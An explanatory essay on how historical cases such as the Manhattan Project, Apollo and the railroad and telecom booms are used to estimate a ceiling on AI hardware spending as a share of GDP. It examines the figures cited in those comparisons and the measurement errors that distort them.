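# Big Science and Infrastructure Booms as Guides to the Limits of AI Spending

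## Spending ceilings and reference classes

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) over the past decade has depended heavily on computing power. Anyone forecasting AI progress over the next five or ten years must therefore guess how far companies and governments can raise their spending on computing hardware. No theory predicts this limit, so forecasters estimate it from historical cases. Some look at giant government-funded research projects, such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. Others look at periods when private investors rushed to build infrastructure for new technologies, such as railways, electricity and telecom fibre.

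These precedents point to very different limits. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put peak spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) and NASA's budget at the height of Apollo at about 0.8 percent. If those peaks are the most that a rich country will spend on one technical goal, AI spending should already have stopped rising. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, reports that US investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings was 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. That is 1.2 percentage points above the 2009 to 2024 average of 1.3 percent, and the increase alone is a larger share of GDP than NASA's budget at its peak.

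The railroads, by contrast, suggest that AI spending could go a good deal higher and then crash. American railroad investment averaged 2.4 percent of GDP in the 1870s, according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2025). The historian Liaquat Ahamed, who has written a book about the 1870s railroad boom, also makes the comparison, and the full headline of his article *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026) ends with the statement that the AI spending boom "terrifies me".

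### From dollars to compute

The AI spending discussed here is mostly capital expenditure (capex), or money spent on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a data-centre campus drawing 200 megawatts costs about $8.2 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for the building and its power supply. To compare spending across centuries, economists use GDP share, which is a year's spending divided by that year's GDP.

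"Compute" is the field's shorthand for computing power. Depending on context it means either the capacity of a stock of chips or the number of calculations that go into training one AI model. Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. The three quantities fit together by simple arithmetic:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Each term in the identity is a multiple, so 1.5 means a 50% increase. For example, sales figures from the research group Epoch AI show that buyers spent about $38.5 billion on the AI chips it tracks in the last quarter of 2024 and about $60.1 billion in the same quarter a year later, both in 2025 dollars. Spending therefore grew by a factor of 1.56. By the end of that year, the average dollar bought about 1.8 times as much performance, mainly because buyers had moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.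 Multiplying the two shows that the computing power sold grew by a factor of about 2.8.

The computing power a dollar buys has grown by an average of 49 percent a year since 2023, but in spurts, with almost no improvement before the middle of 2024. The computing power sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 suggests that spending has multiplied by roughly 1.7 each year.

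A spending ceiling is a level, usually stated as a share of GDP, above which spending on one purpose cannot last. Suppose AI spending reached its ceiling tomorrow. Spending could then grow only as fast as the economy, say 2 percent a year after inflation. If price-performance kept improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, the computing power sold would grow by a factor of 1.02 × 1.49, or about 1.5, each year. It would double every 20 months instead of every nine, so growth would slow a great deal but not end. Price-performance might not keep improving at that rate, however. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes chip design and chip factories in AI investment, and a ceiling would presumably limit spending on them too.

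The identity also leaves out software. Better training methods get more from the same chips, and researchers use the term "effective compute" for computation adjusted for such gains. If investors cut back, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that the fivefold annual growth in training compute will slow substantially and that progress will depend more on algorithms. Better algorithms may not fully make up for the slowdown, because researchers find them by running experiments that need chips.

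*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a model around that dependence. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so halving one halves the other. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, which flatten towards 2030, AI systems in the model reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The proportionality is more durable than these dates, which depend on the trend as it stood in 2025.

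The argument assumes that chips, rather than human or artificial researchers, limit the search for better algorithms. This is a strong assumption. If AI systems could speed up their own development without more hardware, a spending ceiling would matter much less. The empirical support is also modest. Within two families of models, time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory requires, but Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive.

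### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people planning a project tend to study its parts and remaining steps, and that they end up too optimistic. Kahneman later called this approach the inside view. A planner who takes the outside view ignores most of the particulars and forecasts from how similar efforts turned out. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described the underlying habit in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993): decision makers treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

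Kahneman's favourite illustration came from his own work. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells how Kahneman's team, which was writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools, guessed that it needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the match between the expert's figures and the outcome "surely a fluke" and claimed only that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen".

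A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of finished projects that is broad enough for statistics but still comparable to the new project, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. In 2004 the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh expected it to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for surprises. Reviewers estimated £400 million by taking the promoters' base cost of £255 million and adding 57 percent, which past rail projects suggested would be enough four times out of five.

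Reference class forecasting suits trams because so many have been built. For road projects, Flyvbjerg could draw on 172 completed cases. There are only a handful of cases like the Apollo programme or the railway manias, too few to form much of a distribution, which leaves a numerical estimate based on analogy. Flyvbjerg concedes two further limits that bear directly on AI: a suitable class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and the outside view may miss an outcome without precedent.

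A forecaster also has to choose which reference class to use. Any single case belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the choice among them. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it affect the other main accounts of probability as well as the one that defines probability as a frequency within some group. These include the account that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, so a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by calling the estimate a judgement call.

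The choice of reference class can change a spending ceiling tenfold, as an early forecast of AI spending shows. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long the largest AI experiments could keep growing at the pace of the time, when their cost was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. For a government, Carey used the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models and got a limit of 1 percent of GDP, or $200 billion for one experiment. For private companies, Carey used the research budgets of Amazon and Google and got $20 billion.

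The gap hardly affected Carey's conclusion, because costs were climbing so fast that the higher limit let the trend continue for only about another year. The choice of reference class matters more now that growth is slower. If spending grows by a factor of 1.7 each year, a ceiling three times higher takes about two more years to reach, and a ceiling ten times higher takes more than four.

It seems better to choose a reference class by asking what stopped spending in the earlier cases, and whether the same thing could stop AI spending now, than by looking at size or fame, which reveal little about why the money ran out.

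### Ceilings and observed peaks

It is easy to mistake the most that anyone has spent on big science or an infrastructure boom for the most that anyone could have spent.

If a project got all the money it asked for, its peak spending shows only that the ceiling was at least that high. Suppose a country's astronomers ask for 0.1 percent of GDP a year for five years to build a giant telescope. Parliament grants all of it, the telescope opens, and spending drops to almost nothing. Spending peaked at 0.1 percent, but the ceiling could have been 0.2 percent or 2 percent, because nobody asked for more. Now suppose astronomers in a neighboring country ask for 0.5 percent, receive 0.3 percent, and are turned down when they ask for more in each of the next three years. Their peak does give some evidence of where the ceiling was.

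Private booms can produce the opposite error, because their peak spending may exceed any level that could have lasted. Investors can push spending above what the new industry's revenue will support and keep it there until lenders lose confidence.

Carey's limit of 1 percent is a clear example of a peak used as a ceiling. The figure is also shaky because it is the Manhattan Project's cost over three years divided by the GDP of a single year, which makes it more than twice the 0.4 percent that Berg and Ho give for the peak. Carey did call his dates upper bounds and acknowledged that the trend might stop sooner.

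*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) extended a trend in which the compute used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months. If the trend continued, training a single model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and by October 2024 it would cost more than a year of the Apollo program. The paper put Apollo at 2.2 percent of GDP a year, far above other estimates. By 2026, training a model would cost more than US GDP. The paper concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years.

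Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the older trend implied more than tenfold growth. But a national spending ceiling did not cause the slowdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a leading training run at around $500 million, or roughly 0.0017 percent of US GDP.

Lohn and Musser had named two other constraints, the supply of chips and the difficulty of running one training job across very many processors. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds a third. Each further tenfold increase in scale lengthens the wait between starting a project and deploying its product by about a year, and investors who are unsure of their returns prefer to see the results of one project before deciding on the next. Growth in compute can therefore slow while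 spending is still far below any ceiling. Single training runs stayed cheap by national standards, but total spending on AI hardware passed peak spending on the science projects that were supposed to mark the limit.

### The two classes

Big science means very large research or engineering projects that governments mainly fund. The money comes from appropriations, which a legislature usually renews each year. Such a project has little or nothing to sell, so its budget depends on whether politicians still prefer it to other uses of the money, and it typically ends in cuts. Spending on single projects has peaked at well under 1 percent of GDP. AI shares some features of this class, including a rivalry between states. In November 2024, for example, a US congressional commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence. But AI's money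 comes mainly from companies. When Berg and Ho worked out what an Apollo-sized AI budget would buy, they noticed that Nvidia's sales to American companies were already on course to match that budget without a national project.

An infrastructure boom is a period of fast, mostly privately financed building around a new technology. Many firms decide separately how much to spend, each expecting paying customers, and nobody votes on the total. Once their own earnings no longer cover the cost, they turn to lenders and outside investors, and spending is limited by how long those people will wait for revenue. Spending in these booms has reached between one and several percent of GDP, and they usually end in a bust, a sharp fall in investment and asset prices, often with defaults. Van Nieuwerburgh groups AI with canals, railroads, electrification and telecommunications. He also includes highways,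 which governments largely paid for, so the classes overlap. He projects that the AI buildout will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. If he is right, AI will exceed the precedents in this class too, because none of those earlier booms was as large.

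## Measuring a boom as a share of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh's claim that AI will outgrow the railroads is based on comparing two percentages of GDP, and such percentages are less reliable than they look. People writing about the AI boom have put American railroad investment at 2.24, 2.4, 6 and even 20 percent of GDP. The 20 percent figure is almost certainly a mistake. The other three are defensible because they measure different things, so a writer can usually find a railroad figure that makes AI spending look modest or alarming.

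### Where the railroad figures come from

In July 2025 the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky wrote that spending on AI data centres was probably around 20 percent of peak railroad spending, measured as a share of GDP (quoted in Willison, 2025). He put AI at 1.2 percent and the railroads at 6 percent. The 6 percent figure matters most, because it makes AI spending look as if it could still grow a lot.

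In an article that Advisor Perspectives republished, the columnist Justin Fox calculated railroad investment as a share of GDP. He took yearly investment from a 1960 book by the economist Melville Ulmer and divided it by historical GDP estimates from the website MeasuringWorth. The share was close to 6 percent near the start of the 1870s, averaged 2.4 percent over the 1870s and 1880s, and fell to 0.3 percent in the depression that followed the financial crisis of 1893.

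In *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2025) also gives the figure as 6 percent and dates it to 1870. He too credits Ulmer, but through an investment firm's web page that appears to carry Fox's article. The figure has a respectable origin, but the later citations add little independent support, and it describes a year or so at the peak of a very volatile series. Its date has also changed in retelling. The newsletter essay *Financed Like Utilities* assigns it to a boom in the 1880s, about a decade after the peak in Ulmer's data.

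A forum commenter, tripletao, looked for the source of the 20 percent figure and did not find one. The commenter did find research on the decades before the Civil War, which put U.S. railroad investment at about 2.5 percent of GDP in the 1830s and 1840s and 2.9 percent in the 1850s. The commenter guessed that somebody had added several years together. Doing that for the British railway mania gives a similar figure, since investors spent close to 20 percent of one year's GDP over about four years.

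A simpler explanation is that someone misread Kedrosky's post. The 1.2 percent in it is 20 percent of 6 percent, the peak for railroad spending. A quick reader who missed that the 20 percent was a share of that peak would think the railroads had absorbed 20 percent of GDP. Whichever explanation is right, the 20 percent figure should not appear in a comparison with one year of AI spending.

Apart from the peak and the mistake, the estimates agree fairly well. Ahamed puts the 1870s boom at 2 to 3 percent of GDP, and both of Van Nieuwerburgh's averages fall in that range.

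### One comparison, two drafts

Van Nieuwerburgh made the best-known comparison between AI and earlier booms in two 2026 drafts, one dated March and a September version for a conference at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Most of the numbers differ between the two drafts.

EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives the September averages for railroads and telecom. Van Nieuwerburgh gave the others in an October interview. A Chinese financial site published it in translation as *史上最大投资潮！* ("The biggest investment wave in history!"), under the byline 许. The table compares both drafts with Tunguz's figures for single peak years, all as percentages of US GDP.

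| Buildout | March draft, yearly average | September draft, yearly average | Tunguz, peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | – | 0.66 | – |
| Railroads | 2.4 (1865–1890) | 2.24 (1870–1890) | 6.0 (1870) |
| Electrification | 1.1 (1905–1925) | 0.5 | – |
| Interstate highways | 1.6 (1956–1973) | 1.1 | 2.0 (1964) |
| Telecom and fibre | 0.8 (1996–2003) | 1.10 (1996–2003) | 1.2 (2000) |
| AI, projected | 2.8 (2025–2032) | 3.63 (2025–2032) | – |

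Between March and September, the historical estimates changed about as much as the forecast did. The estimate for electrification fell by more than half. The one for telecom rose by more than a third even though the dates stayed the same, so either the definition of telecom investment or the underlying data must have changed. The AI buildout was two and a half times as large as electrification in the March figures and seven times as large in the September figures. The railroad average hardly changed, so it is the most robust of the historical figures, at least as an average.

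The new telecom figure is also hard to reconcile with Tunguz's. An average of 1.1 percent and a peak of 1.2 percent would mean that spending stayed almost flat from 1996 to 2003, even though that period included a boom and a bust. Tunguz cites an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond for the telecom peak, and that figure probably covers a narrower set of companies or equipment than Van Nieuwerburgh's revised average.

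In an interview on the podcast that accompanies Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh warned that the historical estimates do not all use the same basis and that some of the periods are very distant. He added that railroad investment exceeded 4 percent of GDP in some years, and that the railroad average may be a little low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

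That omission may matter more than he suggests. About two-thirds of the AI projection is computing equipment, and chips are arguably comparable to trains, since they do the work, wear out first, and sit on top of a structure that lasts much longer. If the railroad figure excludes trains, a strict comparison would exclude chips, leaving AI at about 1.2 percent of GDP a year, roughly half the railroad average instead of 1.6 times as much. This is the harshest version of the adjustment, and adding trains to the railroad figure would be better if the data allowed it. Still, the claim that AI will be the largest buildout in American history depends on how equipment is counted.

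### From gigawatts to a share of GDP

The AI projection multiplies the data-centre capacity that companies will build, measured in gigawatts of electrical power, by the cost per gigawatt. One gigawatt running continuously would supply about 850,000 average American households.

The figure of $41 billion per gigawatt is five times the $8.2 billion cost of the 200-megawatt campus mentioned earlier. Van Nieuwerburgh allots about $2.2 billion of the campus's cost to the building, $0.4 billion to extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion to computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads leave about 167 of the 200 megawatts for the computers, enough for roughly 1,170 racks, each holding 72 Nvidia chips and costing $4 million.

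In the March draft the rest was easy. Van Nieuwerburgh took the announced and planned projects, which could add as much as 200 gigawatts by 2032 to an installed base of about 50, and multiplied:

200 gigawatts × $41 billion = $8.2 trillion

Spread over eight years, this is a little over $1 trillion a year. If nominal GDP grows by 5 percent a year, it averages about $36 trillion over the period, and the spending is 2.8 percent of GDP.

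The September draft handles the pipeline more carefully, with 183 gigawatts in operation by 2032 and another 118 or so finished later. According to EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh expects a further 227 gigawatts, more than 40 percent of the pipeline, never to be built. At the 2025 price, 183 gigawatts would cost about $7.5 trillion. But the draft now has the price rising by 4 percent a year, and it includes money spent before 2033 on campuses that open afterwards. The total is therefore $10.3 trillion, or 3.63 percent of GDP a year. Compared with March, the buildout completed by 2032 is 9 percent smaller in gigawatts and the cost is 26 percent higher.

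Other versions of the paper are in circulation. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) quotes $9 trillion and 3.22 percent, and *America's Next Great Buildout* (Barber, 2026) mentions a version with a total near $9 trillion.

The interviewer asked Van Nieuwerburgh why the cost of a gigawatt should rise when computation keeps getting cheaper. He answered that better chips deliver more computation per watt, but developers respond by training larger models and users by asking for more. The projection is measured in watts, so improvements in chips do not reduce it. His answer is a reasonable guess about demand, but the projection depends heavily on it.

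The share depends less on assumptions about GDP than on how many gigawatts companies build. In the transcript that 许 published, Van Nieuwerburgh says that 5 percent growth would lower the share to about 3.5 percent, and that even an AI-driven productivity boom with real growth of 4 percent would lower it only to about 3 percent. If companies built a third fewer gigawatts than he expects, the share would fall by a third, to 2.4 percent, the same as the railroads' share.

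The 3.63 percent average also implies a steep rise in spending. The five hyperscalers' capex was about 1.3 percent of GDP in 2025 and is heading for about 2.4 percent in 2026. If those figures are roughly right for the first two years, the remaining six would have to average a little over 4 percent, and no year so far has come near that. The projection describes what the pipeline would cost and doesn't predict whether anyone will pay for it.

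### Peaks, totals and projects

Peaks should be compared with peaks, and averages with averages. A Columbia Business School article about Van Nieuwerburgh's work describes AI investment averaging 2.8 percent of GDP as "larger than the railroad boom at its peak". It was larger than the railroads' average, but their peak year was about twice as high.

Even comparing two averages can mislead if only one includes a crash. The railroad average covers twenty years, including the depression that followed the panic of 1873, when more than a hundred railroads went bankrupt. The telecom average runs to 2003, well after that boom had ended. The AI average covers eight years of projected construction and no bust. If AI investment collapsed in 2029, its average through 2032 would also fall. A fairer test today would compare AI's projected eight years with the railroads' best eight.

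Comparing several years' spending with one year's GDP causes larger errors. Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion total is about 30 percent of current annual GDP. A headline could give that percentage with correct arithmetic, but readers would picture a wartime economy. Tunguz's table seems to contain a smaller error of this kind. It lists the Manhattan Project at 0.9 percent of GDP in 1945, but the project's annual spending peaked at about 0.4 percent. Tunguz probably divided the cost of the entire project by one year's output, as Carey did.

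For finding a ceiling, the most serious mismatch is between a single project and a whole industry. Apollo was one programme with one main customer, while the railroad figure combines the spending of every railroad company in the country, including rivals laying track between the same cities. Tunguz lists both together, with AI between them, so Apollo naturally looks tiny.

No single AI project comes close to Apollo as a share of GDP. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is among the largest single data-centre developments, and the March draft puts its cost at around $30 billion. That is 0.1 percent of one year's GDP, spread over several years of construction, whereas NASA's budget at the height of Apollo was about 0.8 percent in a single year. A whole company's spending comes closer. According to Tunguz, Microsoft is investing $140 billion, which is nearly 0.5 percent of US GDP in 2025 and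 slightly above the Manhattan Project's peak share, although some of that money goes abroad.

AI spending has passed Apollo's share of GDP, but it is the combined spending of many companies, each with its own budget and investors, while Apollo was one line in a federal budget. Passing Apollo's share therefore does not show that AI has exceeded a limit on big science. Apollo's share is better evidence of what Congress would give a national AI project than of what the industry can spend.

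A boom's share of GDP also depends on how broadly the industry is defined. Kedrosky put telecom investment at 1 percent of GDP at its peak. But all kinds of companies were also buying computers and software in the late 1990s, and Fox finds that total private investment in information-processing equipment and software reached 4.6 percent of GDP at the end of 2000. In the second quarter of 2025, with the AI boom well under way, it was 4.4 percent. By then AI had already overtaken the telecom boom on the narrow definition, but investment on the broad definition had not quite matched its dot-com peak and had risen much less, because it started from such a high level.

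### AI spending to date

The figures most often reported in the news come from the accounts of five hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capital spending was about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026. These totals equal about 0.5 percent of US GDP in 2020, 1.3 percent in 2025 and a projected 2.4 percent in 2026.

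These shares divide worldwide spending by the GDP of one country, so a data centre that Microsoft builds in Sweden counts as spending even though it is outside that country. The companies' accounts also include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and omit data centres that other firms build and own, including those the hyperscalers rent. Some of these errors make the share too high and others make it too low, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

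Some analysts start from chip sales instead. In July 2025, Jens Nordvig of the research firm Exante Data extrapolated from Nvidia's revenue and estimated that spending on AI data centres would reach $387 billion that year, or 1.3 percent of GDP, up from 0.8 percent in 2024 and 0.3 percent in 2023. By the time Fox wrote about the estimate that autumn, higher forecasts of Nvidia's revenue had pushed the 2025 figure towards 1.5 percent. Tunguz puts the 2024 share at 1.6 percent, twice Nordvig's figure. Part of the gap may come from how the years are labelled, since Tunguz's $500 billion is 1.6 percent of $30.5 trillion, his GDP figure for 2025.

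A figure of about 2 percent for 2025 also circulated. Willison's extract shows that it included "a standard multiplier", an allowance for the further spending that an investment sets off elsewhere in the economy. Including the multiplier may be useful for estimating the effect on growth, but the resulting figure does not measure spending on data centres, and none of the railroad figures above includes a multiplier.

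National accounts avoid the problem of foreign data centres because they record investment where it takes place, but they do not separate AI from other computing. For the third quarter of 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) puts American investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment, for AI and other uses together, at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP.

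American companies bought plenty of computers before the AI boom, however, and would have gone on buying them without it. Furman therefore extends the trend of 2015 to 2022 and looks at the spending above it. That comes to 1.3 percent of GDP, or about $440 billion a year. So the same quarter of the same accounts gives two shares for AI, one nearly double the other:

- all computing investment: $840 billion ÷ $34 trillion ≈ 2.5 percent
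- computing investment above trend: $440 billion ÷ $34 trillion ≈ 1.3 percent

The exact choice of trend makes little difference. Klein, using the average from 2009 to 2024 as the baseline, found an increase of 1.2 percentage points. Whether one subtracts a baseline at all matters more. Epoch AI counts only above-trend spending on computers but all spending on data-centre construction, and adds its own estimate for networking equipment. The boom can look much smaller when measured by a single category. Econbrowser's *Prospects for Computer Equipment Investment* (2025) reports that investment in computer equipment had risen by just 0.3 percentage points of GDP since the middle of 2023.

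Subtracting imports can reduce the figure further. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the above-trend spending goes to imported goods, including about 90 percent of spending on computers and 10 percent of spending on construction. Imports therefore account for about 1 percentage point of the 1.3 percent of GDP, and American producers supply the remaining 0.3 percent, or about $110 billion a year. This is why Furman, in a simulation using the Federal Reserve's economic model, estimates that the buildout by itself has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

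Official figures for investment in information technology include imported equipment. As Furman explains, the accounts count an imported server as investment and then subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP but remains in the investment figure. Fox concluded that the official figures leave out imported equipment, because Nordvig's estimate of AI spending had risen by 1 percent of GDP in two years while official investment in information technology had risen by only 0.4 percent. Fox's other suggestion, that companies paid for AI by cutting back on other technology, is a more promising explanation. Nvidia's foreign sales may also explain some of the gap.

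Whether to count imports depends on the purpose. They should be left out when measuring how much the boom adds to American output, but a spending ceiling depends on how much money companies can raise, and companies have to fund imported chips just as they fund domestic concrete. Counting imports and excluding ordinary computing puts AI investment in the United States in late 2026 at 1.3 percent of GDP or somewhat more, since some of the computers that companies would have bought anyway now run AI. The upper bound is 2.5 percent. The lower figure is about equal to telecom's share in its peak year, the upper one is about equal to the railroads' average, and both are less than half of the railroads' peak.

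## Science projects funded by the state

The government that ordered Apollo's rockets was their only customer, so the programme's supporters could not point to ticket sales, as a railroad can when it asks investors for more money. They had to keep persuading a president and a Congress that landing on the Moon was worth more than the other things the same money could buy.

### How a project gets its money

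In the United States, an agency first asks the White House budget office for money. The president decides how much of that request to pass on to Congress, which may appropriate more or less. The agency then signs contracts and pays the contractors over the following months or years as they do the work. A project can lose funding at any of the early steps, so it needs a sponsor with a political reason to protect it.

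Apollo's first substantial budget, for fiscal year 1962, shows how much a project's funding can depend on its sponsor's priorities, even when scientific interest in it has not grown. *Appendix 5* of NASA's Apollo chronology records the sum at each stage. NASA originally asked for $29.5 million and raised the request to $72.1 million in March 1961, but the budget office would approve only the original amount. In April the Soviet Union put the first human into space, and President Kennedy asked his advisers whether the United States could beat the Soviets to the Moon. A House bill in May restored the $72.1 million, and the final appropriation was $160 million, more than five times what the budget office had approved that spring.

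By 1966 political support for NASA's spending had weakened. NASA asked for $5.58 billion for fiscal 1967, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, the agency's history of its lunar spacecraft. President Johnson cut the request to $5.012 billion, and Congress cut another $44 million. More than nine-tenths of the total cut therefore came before Congress voted, so congressional votes alone don't show most of it.

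NASA competes for only a small part of the federal budget. Less than 30 percent of federal spending needs approval from Congress each year, according to The Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration. The rest, mainly pensions and health care, is paid automatically. Defence takes about half of the part that Congress votes on, and NASA shares the remainder with all other programmes. Federal spending is now about 23 percent of GDP, so that remainder is at most 3.5 percent of GDP. If NASA received 0.8 percent of GDP today, as it did at its peak, it would take almost a quarter of the remainder.

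The Manhattan Project avoided most of this by keeping Congress uninformed. At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's chief science administrator, estimated that the bomb would cost $400 million. He warned Roosevelt that having to justify the sum to a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) adds that Bush doubted a committee would believe the bomb was anything but science fiction. The final cost was around $2 billion.

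The War Department funded the Manhattan Project from appropriations for the Army Corps of Engineers and from a vague fund called "Expediting Production", and its officials told Congress as little as they could in closed sessions. By February 1945 the secrecy was getting difficult to maintain. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), Under Secretary Robert Patterson wrote that the project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people, and that members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. Representative Albert Engel was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of the costs and letting four trusted members of Congress visit the sites. The war ended that summer, so nobody learned how long Congress would have kept funding a project it could not examine.

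### What the two projects cost

Most comparisons of the two projects go back to Deborah Stine's 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Stine put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion over five years and that of Apollo at $19.4 billion over fourteen. Each took about 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year. Their shares of federal spending differed more, at 1.0 percent for the Manhattan Project and 2.2 percent for Apollo.

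The Manhattan Project figures hold up, except that Stine gives 1946 as the peak year. Spending can equal both 1.0 percent of the federal budget and 0.4 percent of GDP only if the government is spending about 40 percent of GDP. It did so in 1944 and 1945, but by 1946 the share had dropped to 24.8 percent, according to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2009, Historical Tables*. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944 as the peak. For a while, the monthly rate was higher than the annual figure implies. Spending had reached $100 million a month by the middle of 1944, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history adapted from the Department of Energy's own. A full year at that rate would have come to nearly 0.6 percent of GDP.

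Of the Manhattan Project's spending, 63 percent went to the uranium works at Oak Ridge, 21 percent to the plutonium works at Hanford, and about 4 percent to the physicists at Los Alamos. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) calculates from the official history that 73 percent of the total was capital spending on plant rather than operating costs. In that respect, the project looks more like today's data-centre construction than a research grant.

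NASA spent $5.93 billion in fiscal 1966, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. Apollo's own funding that year was $2.97 billion, half as much, according to the table that NASA's historians printed as *Appendix H*. Writers often treat NASA's whole budget as Apollo's, so the last two rows below show both figures as shares of the same GDP and the same federal total.

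| | Total cost | Peak year | Peak-year spending | Share of GDP | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $2.2 billion | 1944 | about $0.9 billion | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $19.4 billion | 1966 | $3.0 billion | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| All of NASA, 1960–1973 | $49.4 billion | 1966 | $5.9 billion | 0.8% | 4.4% |

The Apollo row is too low. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, examined NASA's yearly budget submissions and found that Stine's data leave out the launch sites, the space centres and the salaries of NASA's own staff. The data also include tests that NASA seems never to have paid for. Dreier's total for Apollo is $25.8 billion, a third higher than Stine's. If the missing costs rose and fell in step with the rest, Apollo's peak was about 0.5 percent of GDP. The timing probably differed somewhat, since launch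 pads have to be built before launches, but the true peak must lie between 0.4 percent and NASA's 0.8 percent.

Percentages for Apollo are also sometimes wrong because people confuse what they are percentages of. Lohn and Musser state that Apollo took 2.2 percent of GDP a year, but this is probably Stine's figure for its share of federal spending, mislabeled. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts NASA at 5.3 percent of the federal budget in 1965, while the spending tables put it at 4.3 percent. The higher number probably comes from an older definition of the budget that excluded Social Security and other trust funds.

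### How the projects ended

A state project can reach its goal, lose funding while work continues, or be cancelled by a vote. The Manhattan Project reached its goal in the summer of 1945, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over its factories. Spending continued after the bomb was built because the government now wanted a stockpile.

Apollo reached its goal too, but its funding began to fall years earlier. Congress's appropriations to NASA peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, four years before anyone walked on the Moon, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. Spending peaked a year later because contractors were still working through earlier appropriations. In fiscal 1969, which ended sixteen days before Apollo 11 took off, Apollo's funding was 32 percent below its peak.

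Congress losing interest explains part of that fall, but a project of this kind also costs less once its machines are built. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, attribute the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's move from development into operations. Funding for the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, fell by more than half between 1966 and 1969, while a new budget line for flying the missions appeared at $546 million.

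The cuts fell on Apollo's later landings and its planned follow-on programme. For fiscal 1968 Congress gave NASA 98 percent of its request for Apollo, but only 69 percent of its request for Apollo Applications, which would have reused the hardware after the first landings. In 1970 NASA cancelled three of the ten landings it had planned. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA stated in its 1973 budget proposal that Apollo had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required".

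NASA's spending fell by $1.2 billion between 1966 and 1968, while total federal spending rose by almost a third. The Vietnam War helped to push up the military budget by $24 billion, and spending on health and welfare programmes more than doubled as Medicare got under way. Cutting NASA hardly helped to pay for these increases, but it was easier than cutting a programme with more voters behind it.

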